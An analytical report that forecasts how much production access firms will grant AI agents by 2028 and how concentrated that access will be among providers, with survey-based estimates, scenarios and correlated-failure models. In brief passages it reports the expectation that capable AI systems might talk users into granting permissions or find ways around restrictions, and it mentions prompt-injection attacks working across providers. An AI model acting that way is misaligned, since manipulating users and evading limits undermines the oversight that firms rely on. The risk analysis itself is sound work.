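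One factor is the deployment context, meaning the task and its setting. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses less risk than one that selects its targets. Another is the system's affordances, the resources through which it can affect the world, such as an email connection. The last is permissions, which determine what the system may do with those resources. An agent might be able to open a social media site, for example, but have no permission to post. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the affordances and permissions that the task requires, reviewing them regularly, and ruling out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

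If firms followed this advice, access would fall most in the systems with the highest weights. The playbook describes its measures as practical without complex or costly technology. That seems optimistic for permissions, because it is hard to work out in advance the minimum access an agent needs. The playbook also recommends that deployers look for failures that could spread between connected systems. A firm can do that for its own systems, but it can't see how many other firms rely on the same provider. Concentration could therefore stay the same even if every firm limited its agents well.

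Stix and colleagues doubt that the limits would last. They expect competition and the prospect of large gains to lead firms and governments to grant broader access, even if they start out cautious. More capable systems might also talk users into granting permissions, or find ways around the restrictions. The playbook gives no probabilities or dates, so a forecaster can't take a growth rate from it. But it suggests that forecasters shouldn't assume the restraint observed in 2026 will continue unchanged, as does Illumio's finding that 70% of its respondents had dropped a human approval within a year.

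## Projecting access and concentration to 2028

Forecasters have no historical series of delegated access to extend to 2028. They can instead break access into shares that surveys and usage data at least partly cover, project each share, and multiply the projections. The split among providers needs its own projection, because firms could double their agents' access without changing any provider's share.

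### A chain of four shares

Take one system, such as the cloud infrastructure that runs a firm's services. The share of firms whose agents can change it without a person approving each change is:

exposed share = *a* × *c* × *w* × *u*

- *a* is the share of firms that use agents.
- *c* is the share of those firms that have connected an agent to the system.
- *w* is the share of the connected firms that let the agent make changes there.
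- *u* is the share of firms allowing changes that don't require approval for each one.

Each share after the first is conditional, meaning it is calculated only among firms that passed the previous step. Multiplying the shares is valid only if they are conditional.

Surveys mostly report shares of all respondents rather than shares of those who met the previous condition. In Check Point's report, 64% of organisations had agents and 12% had given them privileged access to core systems. The 12% already covers all organisations, so multiplying it by 64% gives an incorrect 7.7%. Among organisations with agents, the share that had given them this access is 12/64, or 19%, and multiplying that by 64% gives the correct 12%. The error grows as more conditions are added. If 80 of 100 firms use agents, 40 connect them to a system, 20 allow changes and 10 skip approval, the exposed share is 10%, but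 multiplying 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% gives 0.64%.

Limiting every survey to firms that use agents reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because a firm that is bold about one step is probably bold about the next. Suppose a quarter of these firms are bold and the rest are cautious.

| Share of agent-using firms | Bold | Cautious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the system | 80% | 20% | 35% |
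| Would allow changes | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Would skip approval | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 13.4% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 4.3%, less than a third of the true 13.4%. Most of the firms that connect the system are bold, so 54% of them allow changes, and 71% of those skip approval. A survey can avoid this underestimate by asking about all the steps in one question.

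For cloud infrastructure in 2026, Baron's survey suggests about 80% for *a* and 55% for *c*. No survey measures *w* or *u*. Assuming 60% for *w* and 75% for *u* gives an exposed share of 20%. This is between Check Point's 12% for privileged access and the 26% or more of Illumio's respondents who permit autonomous actions in production. Those surveys count somewhat different things, so 20% is a rough starting point.

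It also applies only to the larger firms that tend to answer security surveys. Benaich warns that adoption estimates for different populations can't be averaged into one rate. *Agent Adoption* (2025), from the technology research company IDC, reports that 40% of American and 27% of Chinese enterprises had agents in production. With *a* at 40% and the other terms unchanged, the exposed share is 10%.

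The last term also needs a careful definition. *How are AI agents used?* cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. An agent can delete a database in fewer than ten steps, so a firm that sets this limit may still belong in *u*.

### Two curves through the same two points

Each share also needs a growth curve. The UK AI Security Institute's download data are a useful test case because action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

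A logistic curve is S-shaped and, in its standard form, levels off at 100%. On this curve, the odds (action downloads divided by all other downloads) grow by a constant percentage each month. The odds rose from 0.37 to 1.86 in 15 months, or about 11% a month. Another 12 months at that rate would bring them to 6.75, making action downloads 87% of the total by February 2027.

Merlin Stein, the study's author, fitted a different curve:

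*y*(*t*) = *L* − (*L* − *y*₀)e^(−*kt*)

Here *y*₀ is the starting share, *L* is the limit and *k* sets the speed. Each month the share closes the same fraction of its remaining distance to the limit, so growth is fastest at the start. The forecast depends heavily on the limit, which two data points can't determine. All the curves below start at 27% and pass through 65% in February 2026.

| Curve | December 2026 | February 2027 | December 2028 |
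|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 84% | 87% | 99% |
| Plateau at 100% | 79% | 81% | 93% |
| Plateau at 80% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| Plateau at 70% | 69% | 69% | 70% |

Stein used all the monthly figures, which carry more information than the two endpoints, but even a full series can leave the limit very uncertain. General-purpose tools' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and he estimated a limit of 55% with an interval from 50% to 100%. The growth could be almost over, or it could continue until general-purpose tools account for all downloads.

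The starting value matters much less. With the 24% in the Institute's online summary, the logistic forecast for February 2027 is 88% instead of 87%. For servers from registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%, the forecast is 94%.

Agents usually have to read something before they can change it, so people will keep downloading tools that read. This is a reason to expect the share of downloads going to tools that make changes to level off below 100%. A logistic curve is better suited to the share of firms using agents than to the mix of tools they download, because firms that adopt agents can prompt others to do the same, and every firm may eventually adopt them.

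Extrapolating growth without a limit quickly gives absurd results. Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, doubling about every seven and a half weeks. At that pace, they would exceed ten trillion a month by the end of 2028, or more than a thousand per person.

### Newer data on tools

An updated action share for December 2026 would help to choose between the curves, because the logistic forecast is already 15 points above the lowest plateau by then. The newer studies don't provide one.

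The largest count comes from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 124,267 MCP servers from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1.33 million tools from their source code, 7.5 times as many as the Institute had. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the Institute left out projects with no GitHub stars and Tang and colleagues searched many more places. The two studies also sorted tools into different categories. Tang and colleagues found that 85% of tools serve fields outside software development, while the Institute found that 67% are for software and IT, but this difference may reflect classification more than any change in the tools.

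*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that the number of servers in the registry rose from 16,548 on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. The share that run only on their developer's or another company's machines rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, overtaking the share that users install themselves. The paper does not claim a trend from two snapshots 39 days apart. If the shift continues, download counts will cover a shrinking part of agents' access and will probably miss more of the servers that hold many customers' credentials in one place.

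*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) studied where such hosted servers run, but it measured them only once, in June 2025, using two public registries. Repeating the measurement would give forecasters their first time series on concentration among hosts.

### Published forecasts

Gartner and IDC publish the most quoted forecasts about agents, but neither forecasts agents' permissions. Both sell research and advice to companies that buy or make technology, so they benefit when clients believe a market is about to change quickly.

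Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. This measure counts applications, so a payroll program whose agent nobody has switched on counts as much as one whose agent pays the staff. Gartner also writes "up to 40%" in the same announcement, and almost any result would satisfy that version. It adds that people often mistake simpler assistants for agents, so the result will depend on who classifies them. There seems to be no public count of enterprise applications that could settle the forecast.

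Gartner revised the announcement ten days after publishing it. The original press release (Gartner, 2025) said that agents "will drive" about 30% of revenue from enterprise application software, while the revised version said that they "could drive" that share by 2035 in a best case. Gartner had earlier forecast that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028, a figure that ClawBeat's *Agentic AI* (2026) was still repeating in August. That is a lower share two years later, though "agentic AI" and "task-specific agents" may not mean the same thing.

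Forecasts of the number of agents are even harder to reconcile. IDC expects more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. It counts agents inside applications, standalone agents, and agents that firms configure or build themselves. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average company in the global Fortune 500 will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

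IDC's forecast implies about 25 million agents in 2025, while Gartner's implies fewer than 7,500 at 500 of the world's largest companies, so the two firms must be counting different things. Gartner's figure for 2028 amounts to about one agent for each of the roughly 70 million people those companies employ, which makes the ten-thousandfold growth in its forecast less strange. Opsin found the same ratio in its customers' systems, although its count included drafts. Gartner (2026) also forecasts more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030, counting those that individuals and governments create as well.

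IDC has lowered its forecast of the number of AI agents. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025) quotes the earlier forecast in its title. If IDC's newer total grew at a steady rate from 2025, it would reach about 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the earlier figure. IDC kept to the lower forecast in April 2026, when Perilli (2026) presented it in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*. Over shorter periods, however, IDC has become more bullish. In August 2025, IDC (2025) expected enterprises' third-party and custom-built agents to increase tenfold within five years, and by December it expected the 2,000 largest companies' use of agents to grow tenfold by 2027.

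Some of IDC's details are also hard to interpret. It forecasts 217 billion agent actions a day and 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" to support them, or about 17 per action. A model typically processes thousands of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) for a single action, so the 3.7 trillion makes more sense as a number of calls to a model.

Even an accurate count of agents would be a poor measure of their access. At 43% of the organisations in Baron's survey, agents run under shared service accounts, so a thousand agents sharing an account may have the same permissions as one. IDC's and Gartner's totals are better evidence that firms will struggle to review each agent by hand.

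In June 2025, however, Gartner also predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls. The forecast can't be checked until then, and it covers projects, not access. A cancelled project can leave its permissions in place, as finished cloud projects often did. In a separate survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, so many firms may still be far from giving agents access to every department.

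### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions have stated resolution rules, appears to have no question about how concentrated agents' access will be. Its closest question is about revenue. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 70% chance that the two largest AI labs would together be earning more than $1 trillion a year in 2030, but only nine people had answered. Revenue is a poor guide to access for the same reasons that spending is.

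Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median of July 2028 from 14 forecasters. It covers access that nobody granted, so a "yes" wouldn't show whether firms were granting more.

### Projecting the split among providers

The simplest way to project concentration is to forecast the two largest providers' combined share first and then the split between them. Ramp's token data suggest that the combined share is steadier than the split. The next table shows the resulting HHI, assuming the rest of the market is divided equally among three providers when the combined share is 85% and among four when it is 60%.

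| Combined share of the top two | Even split | 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The combined share affects the HHI more than which provider is largest or how far it leads. It is also the better quantity to forecast when two companies keep overtaking each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

Concentration could keep rising at its recent pace through 2028, but a single year's change is no reason to expect that. The HHI in Menlo Ventures' spending data rose by 0.12 between 2025 and 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to 0.65, the level of a two-company market in which one provider holds about 77%.

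Forecasters also have to convert shares of spending into shares of access. Counting the agents that come with office, IT and human-resources software should lower the HHI for agent products. The effect on the HHI for models depends on whose models the software makers use, which they seldom publish.

At the tool layer, Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail. Across their collection, 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative and 74.1% had at least 20, although nearly a quarter of the capabilities they identified had only one tool. Alternatives let access spread, but firms still have to choose them. All 18 email tools also depend on Gmail, so using several of them wouldn't reduce a firm's dependence on Google.

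Multiplying the chain by the provider split works only if every provider's customers grant similar access. If one provider's customers allow far more unapproved changes than another's, each provider needs its own chain.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios below are illustrative and do not come from a published forecast. They cover agents' access to production cloud infrastructure at larger firms in rich countries. Their inputs and probabilities are judgments informed by the evidence above.

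Two thresholds separate the three outcomes. If less than 25% of firms let agents change production systems without approval for each change, limits have held. At 25% or more, the outcome depends on the access-weighted HHI of model providers. Access has spread if the HHI is below 0.33, which is equivalent to more than three equal-sized providers, and a few providers hold most of it if the HHI is 0.33 or higher.

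| | Access spreads | A few hold most | Limits hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using agents (*a*) | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Of those, connect production (*c*) | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| Of those, allow changes (*w*) | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Of those, skip approval (*u*) | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Exposed share | 49% | 58% | 16% |
| Top two providers' share of access | 60% | 85% | Any |
| HHI | 0.22–0.27 | 0.37–0.46 | Any |
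| Probability | 20–40% | 40–60% | 10–30% |

Most likely, a few providers will hold most of the access, because this outcome requires the least change. The HHI of business API spending is already 0.41, and many competing agent products run on models from the same companies. This forecast depends most on the assumption that the providers businesses spend the most on will also get the most powerful permissions. If most production access instead runs through agents from established software companies that use a wide range of models, this scenario could be wrong even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their lead in revenue.

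For access to spread, firms would have to move a large share of consequential work to models from Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI or the makers of open-weight models. Prices and easy switching make this possible, but so far nearly all firms that pay for open-weight platforms also pay OpenAI or Anthropic. The scenario therefore depends mainly on whether firms replace the leading providers' agents or just add others. A firm that gives a second provider the same permissions as the first lowers the HHI but can now suffer from a fault at either one.

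Limits on agents' access could hold because of a serious incident, stricter insurers or regulators, or products that grant permissions for one task at a time. This scenario depends on a few large providers making narrow permissions and human approval the default. Experience with cloud computing suggests that voluntary effort may not be enough, since firms kept unused permissions even when they had tools to remove them. An exposed share of 16% would also be slightly below the rough estimate for 2026, so limits would have to spread about as fast as adoption.

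The scenarios differ least in the number of firms using agents. The exposed share is 3.6 times as high in "a few hold most" as in "limits hold". Approval contributes a factor of 1.70, permission to make changes 1.55, connections 1.31, and adoption only 1.06. Most public forecasts and surveys focus on adoption, which has little room left to rise among large firms.

### If AI progress is much faster

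The probabilities above already allow for a large acceleration. In November, the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might advance, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

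They extrapolated AI's research skill, the help researchers report getting from it, and the share of Anthropic's research it carries out. These simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the AI researcher. Their more detailed model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

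The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, the speed-up that METR's estimate implies had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. Forecasters should take the new dates seriously but expect them to change again.

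Such systems would raise the last three terms of the chain. An AI can't do an accountant's whole job without access to the accounts, and people are already less involved in agents' harder tasks. If 90% of agent-using firms connected agents to production systems, 95% of those let the agents make changes, and 95% of those didn't require approval, the exposed share would be 77%. Firms would have at least a year to reach that level if the technology arrived before 2028, but security reviews and old software could slow them down.

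The effect on concentration is less certain. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of its rivals and attract the most valuable work. But AI also makes competing tools cheaper to build. The Institute found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Products and connectors could therefore multiply while more of them rely on the same one or two models.

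The next table gives illustrative probabilities for both cases.

| Scenario | White-collar automation before 2028 | Later | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access spreads | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| A few hold most | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Limits hold | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Faster progress makes broad access more valuable, but it also gives governments and firms more reason to restrict it. These effects roughly cancel out, so the chance that limits hold is the same in both columns. Weighting the columns 35% and 65%, in either order, instead of equally moves the chance of "a few hold most" only to 47% or 53%, so the judgments inside the table matter more than the exact arrival date.

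Faster progress could also make the forecast harder to check. Stein notes that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

### Questions that could be resolved

A forecast can depend on how its question is worded. In 2025, Metaculus showed a 95% chance that an AI shopping agent would achieve "significant commercial deployment" by the end of 2026. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* tracks a stricter prediction, that a major retailer will report that agents' checkouts account for more than 5% of its online sales, and no retailer had done so. Only the second prediction has a threshold that outsiders can check.

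The following questions cover different links in the chain and different layers of concentration.

1. **Will action tools make up at least 80% of MCP server downloads in February 2028?** The UK AI Security Institute's dashboard or next report decides, using its 2026 definition of an action tool. The question is void if the Institute publishes no comparable figure by 30 June 2028.

2. **Will at least 40% of large firms let agents change production systems without a person approving each change?** The first survey to meet four conditions decides: fieldwork in the second half of 2028, at least 1,000 firms with 1,000 or more employees each, a published questionnaire, and no sponsor that sells AI or security products. The answer must be a share of all firms surveyed, including those without agents. The question is void if no such survey appears by 30 June 2029.

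3. **Will the HHI of business API spending be 0.45 or higher in 2028?** Menlo Ventures' annual report for 2028 decides. The calculation squares each named provider's share and counts "others" as zero, which gives 0.41 for 2026. The question is void if Menlo publishes no shares by 31 January 2029.

4. **Will the ten most widely configured MCP servers account for at least half of all configured connections?** *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset that links servers to the software projects that list them in their settings, could decide this. Each pairing of a project and a server counts once, and the first release after 1 July 2028 applies. Forecasters should calculate the 2026 value before they answer. The dataset records configured connections, which projects may never use, and its matching of servers to projects is still uncertain. The question is void if no release appears by 30 June 2029.

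5. **Will at least two of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude send email by default without asking the user to approve each message?** The companies' help pages on 31 December 2028 decide, for a new personal account in the United States that has just connected a mailbox. Approval by an automated checker counts as no human approval. If a company's pages don't state the default, a recorded test on a new account decides for that product.

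6. **Will the EU supervise a specialist AI company as a critical supplier to finance?** This resolves "yes" if the list of critical suppliers under DORA in force on 31 December 2028 names OpenAI, Anthropic or another company that earned most of its latest reported annual revenue from its own AI models. A cloud company that resells those models doesn't count.

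## How concentration changes the size of correlated failures

In the simplest model of provider failures, moving access from many small providers to a few large ones makes failures rarer but much bigger, while the amount of access that fails in an average year stays the same.

### The same average, different extremes

Suppose each provider has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, independently of the others. A failure here means a fault or break-in that affects all the access running through the provider. Its reach, the fraction of all delegated access that it affects, is therefore the provider's share, *sᵢ*. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if provider *i* fails that year and 0 if it doesn't. The total share of access affected during the year is

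*R* = *s₁X₁* + *s₂X₂* + … + *sₙXₙ*

Each *Xᵢ* averages *p*, and the shares add up to 1, so *R* averages *p* however the market is divided. The variance of *R*, which measures how far it strays from that average, does depend on the division. Each *Xᵢ* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying *Xᵢ* by *sᵢ* multiplies its variance by *sᵢ*², and the variances of independent quantities add up. The sum of squared shares is the HHI, so

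variance of *R* = *p*(1 − *p*) × HHI

If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen for illustration, an average of 2% of access fails each year both in a market of ten equal providers (HHI 0.10) and in one where three providers have 50%, 30% and 20% (HHI 0.38). The standard deviation of the share that fails each year is 4.4 percentage points with ten providers and 8.6 with three, or 1.95 times as large.

| Access affected in a year | Chance with ten equal providers | Chance with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% |
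|---|---|---|
| Any | 18% | 5.9% |
| At least 20% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| At least 30% | 0.09% | 4.0% |
| At least 50% | Under 0.0001% | 2.0% |

With ten providers, three have to fail in the same year before 30% of access is affected. With three providers, a failure at either of the two largest is enough, so a disruption of that size is about 46 times as likely. But the ten-provider market is three times as likely to have at least one failure during the year, so the concentrated market is better for someone who cares only about whether any provider fails.

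Whether the larger swings are worse depends on how damage grows with the amount of access a failure affects. If doubling the access affected doubles the damage, average damage is the same in both markets. If it quadruples the damage, average damage is 3.3 times as high with three providers. Damage could grow that fast because insurers, banks and security specialists can help only so many victims at once. But a failure that affects half the market gets noticed and fixed quickly, while ten small ones might go undetected for months.

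Total access affects the size of the swings more than concentration does, at least across the ranges in the 2028 scenarios. Raising the exposed share from 16% to 58% would alone make the swings 3.6 times as large. Raising the HHI from 0.22 to 0.46 would make them only 1.45 times as large, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the HHI.

### When providers fail together

Providers that share software, suppliers or weaknesses won't fail independently. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two providers' failures. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail in the same years. Each pair of providers then adds 2*sᵢsⱼρp*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Because the shares add up to 1, the sum of 2*sᵢsⱼ* over all pairs is 1 − HHI, which gives

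variance of *R* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [HHI + *ρ*(1 − HHI)]

The next table uses the same two markets, again with *p* = 2%.

| *ρ* | Standard deviation, ten equal providers | Standard deviation, three providers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 points | 8.6 points | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 1.12 |

Correlation makes both markets riskier and more alike. At *ρ* = 0.3, ten equal providers produce nearly the same swings as three unequal providers that fail independently. Adding more providers would help little, because even thousands of tiny ones couldn't bring the standard deviation below 7.7 points. Spreading access across more companies therefore does much less good if they share the same weaknesses.

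For rare events, a correlation of 0.3 is a strong link. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both err, which also works for two providers:

chance that both fail = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If each provider has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 0.04% at *ρ* = 0 and 0.63% at *ρ* = 0.3. At the higher correlation, if one provider fails, the other has a 31% chance of failing in the same year.

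With three or more providers, *ρ* is not enough to determine the chance that they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for models' errors, and the ten-provider market shows how much it matters. Suppose a shared cause brings down all ten providers in 0.61% of years, and in other years each fails independently with probability 1.4%. That gives *p* = 2% and *ρ* = 0.3. The same two values also arise if no single cause strikes everyone but the level of risk varies from year to year, so that most years are quiet and a few are bad for the whole industry. (The figures below draw each year's risk from a beta distribution.)

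| Ten equal providers, *p* = 2%, *ρ* = 0.3 | One shared cause | Risk varies by year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least 30% of access is affected | 0.64% | 2.8% |
| Chance that all access is affected | 0.61% | 0.03% |

The variance is identical in the two columns, but the chance of losing everything differs by a factor of about 24. In the three-provider market, the chance that at least 30% is affected is 3.4% in both columns. Concentration therefore makes a failure of that size about five times as likely if there is one shared cause, but only 1.2 times as likely if risk varies by year. An average correlation won't reveal specific causes that could take down every provider, so forecasters who worry most about the worst case need to look for those causes directly.

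### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for serious yearly failures at AI providers. The closest evidence comes from tests that give many models the same questions. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from more than 350 models. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

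Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder to reduce risk by spreading work among the market leaders.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of *ρ*. Later papers have measured the correlation itself.

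| Source | Models | Task | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 67 | Open-ended mathematics | 0.53 |
| Chen | 18 | Competitive programming | 0.27 |
| Chen | 52 | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.25 |
| Kohli | 9 | Drawing inferences from short texts | 0.33–0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | Judging whether claims are true | 0.25 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) for *k* models. This formula is the reciprocal of the bracket in the variance formula when all shares are equal, so it also applies to a market. For example, ten equal providers at *ρ* = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7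 independent ones.

Correlated failures also affect firms that use one model to check another's actions. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when the models share a blind spot, the failure looks like successful confirmation. For example, if both models miss a forged invoice, the firm sees two approvals.

Using models from different developers lowers the correlation, but not by much. On a mix of general tests, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity and found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

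That result doesn't apply to rare failures, where diversity among developers reduces joint failures by a larger proportion. The models in that experiment were wrong so often that many of their shared errors would have occurred by chance. If each of two providers fails in 2% of years, they would rarely fail together by chance, and at *ρ* = 0.3 correlation accounts for 94% of the probability that both fail. Lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut that probability by about a quarter, from 0.75% to 0.55%.

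### From test questions to failures in use

The correlation between models' errors on test questions can be a poor predictor of how often agents fail together in use. Tests measure that correlation across questions, but the model of access uses the correlation of failures across years. Many models err together on a hard test question because they all get it at the same moment, whereas two firms' agents will rarely receive the same hard task on the same day.

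The result also depends on the question format. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong. Agents' work is mostly open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model fails at the same task.

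A shared mistake does no direct damage if the agents can't act on it. *How are AI agents used?* notes that an agent's tools determine whether a flaw in its model leads to harmful actions, so correlated errors matter more as people give agents more tools for taking actions and stop requiring approval.

Many failures don't depend on the model's answers. A thief can steal one agent product's tokens without any model making a mistake, and test scores don't predict whether a rival's tokens are safe. A flaw in a developer kit that most MCP servers use could expose providers whose models rarely make the same errors. *ρ* may be close to 0 for the token theft, but it could be close to 1 for the developer kit flaw among the affected servers.

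Attackers can narrow the gap between failure correlations in tests and in real use, because they can show many agents the same malicious text at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks worked on models from several providers in a competition run with several AI companies and two government institutes.

Outages have their own shared causes. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on 3 September 2026. Ticong (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that the three overlapped for 93 minutes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

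There are two plausible links between the outages. Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some users also suspected that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro. If that can happen, users who switch to a backup cause some of the correlated failures that make the backup less useful. But one morning is too little data to estimate *ρ*, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described it as unusual for all three to go down at once.

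For break-ins at separate companies, 0.3 therefore looks more like a cautious upper estimate than a central one, and a forecaster could reasonably start with a value between 0 and 0.1. For flaws that attackers can exploit across models, values of 0.25 to 0.5 are easier to defend. These ranges are judgments and should be replaced as soon as someone publishes a record of each provider's serious failures.

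### Shared algorithms without a shared failure

Relying on the same model could do harm even when nothing fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) set out the theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

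If both firms use the algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it would have judged the candidates independently and might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, each firm can do best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would do better on average if neither used it.

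The comparison with AI providers is partly sound. A firm that picks the most accurate or cheapest agent has no reason to consider how its choice affects other firms' risk, so sensible individual decisions can produce a market more concentrated than its customers would want. But the loss in the hiring model arises because the firms compete for the same people. A similar loss could occur with agents that trade the same shares, but it is less clear why it would occur with agents that pay different firms' invoices.

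The size of the loss is also disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether that holds in other models. Forecasters of large failures can take this theory as a reason to watch concentration in competitive markets, but it doesn't give them a number to add to the variance.

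### Outages and misuse

So far, "failure" has covered both outages, in which agents stop working, and misuse, in which their access is used harmfully. Misuse can result from stolen tokens, an attacker's hidden instructions or the agent's own mistake. Adding a second provider lowers the risk of an outage but raises the risk of misuse.

Suppose a firm hires two independent vendors, gives both full access, and can do all its work with either. Each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a year and, separately, a 2% chance of misuse. The firm's work stops only if both vendors are out. If we treat outages in the same year as simultaneous, the probability of this is 0.02² = 0.04%. But misuse by either vendor would harm the firm, and the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%.

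| Arrangement | All work stops | At least one case of misuse | Average share of the firm's access exposed to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two vendors, each with full access | 0.04% | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| Two vendors, each with half the access | 0.04% | 3.96% | 2% |

The last two arrangements both have an HHI of 0.5. Duplicating access exposes nearly twice as much of it to misuse on average as splitting it does, but splitting it creates a 3.9% chance that half the work stops and the other vendor can't take over. A concentration index can't distinguish these arrangements, so forecasters also need to know how often firms give the same permission to more than one provider.

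A second vendor makes a total outage less likely but makes at least one case of misuse more likely. Correlation between the vendors' failures weakens both effects, but proportionally it changes the chance of a total outage much more. As *ρ* increases from 0 to 0.3, the chance of a total outage rises from 0.04% to 0.63%, while the chance of at least one case of misuse falls from 3.96% to 3.4%.

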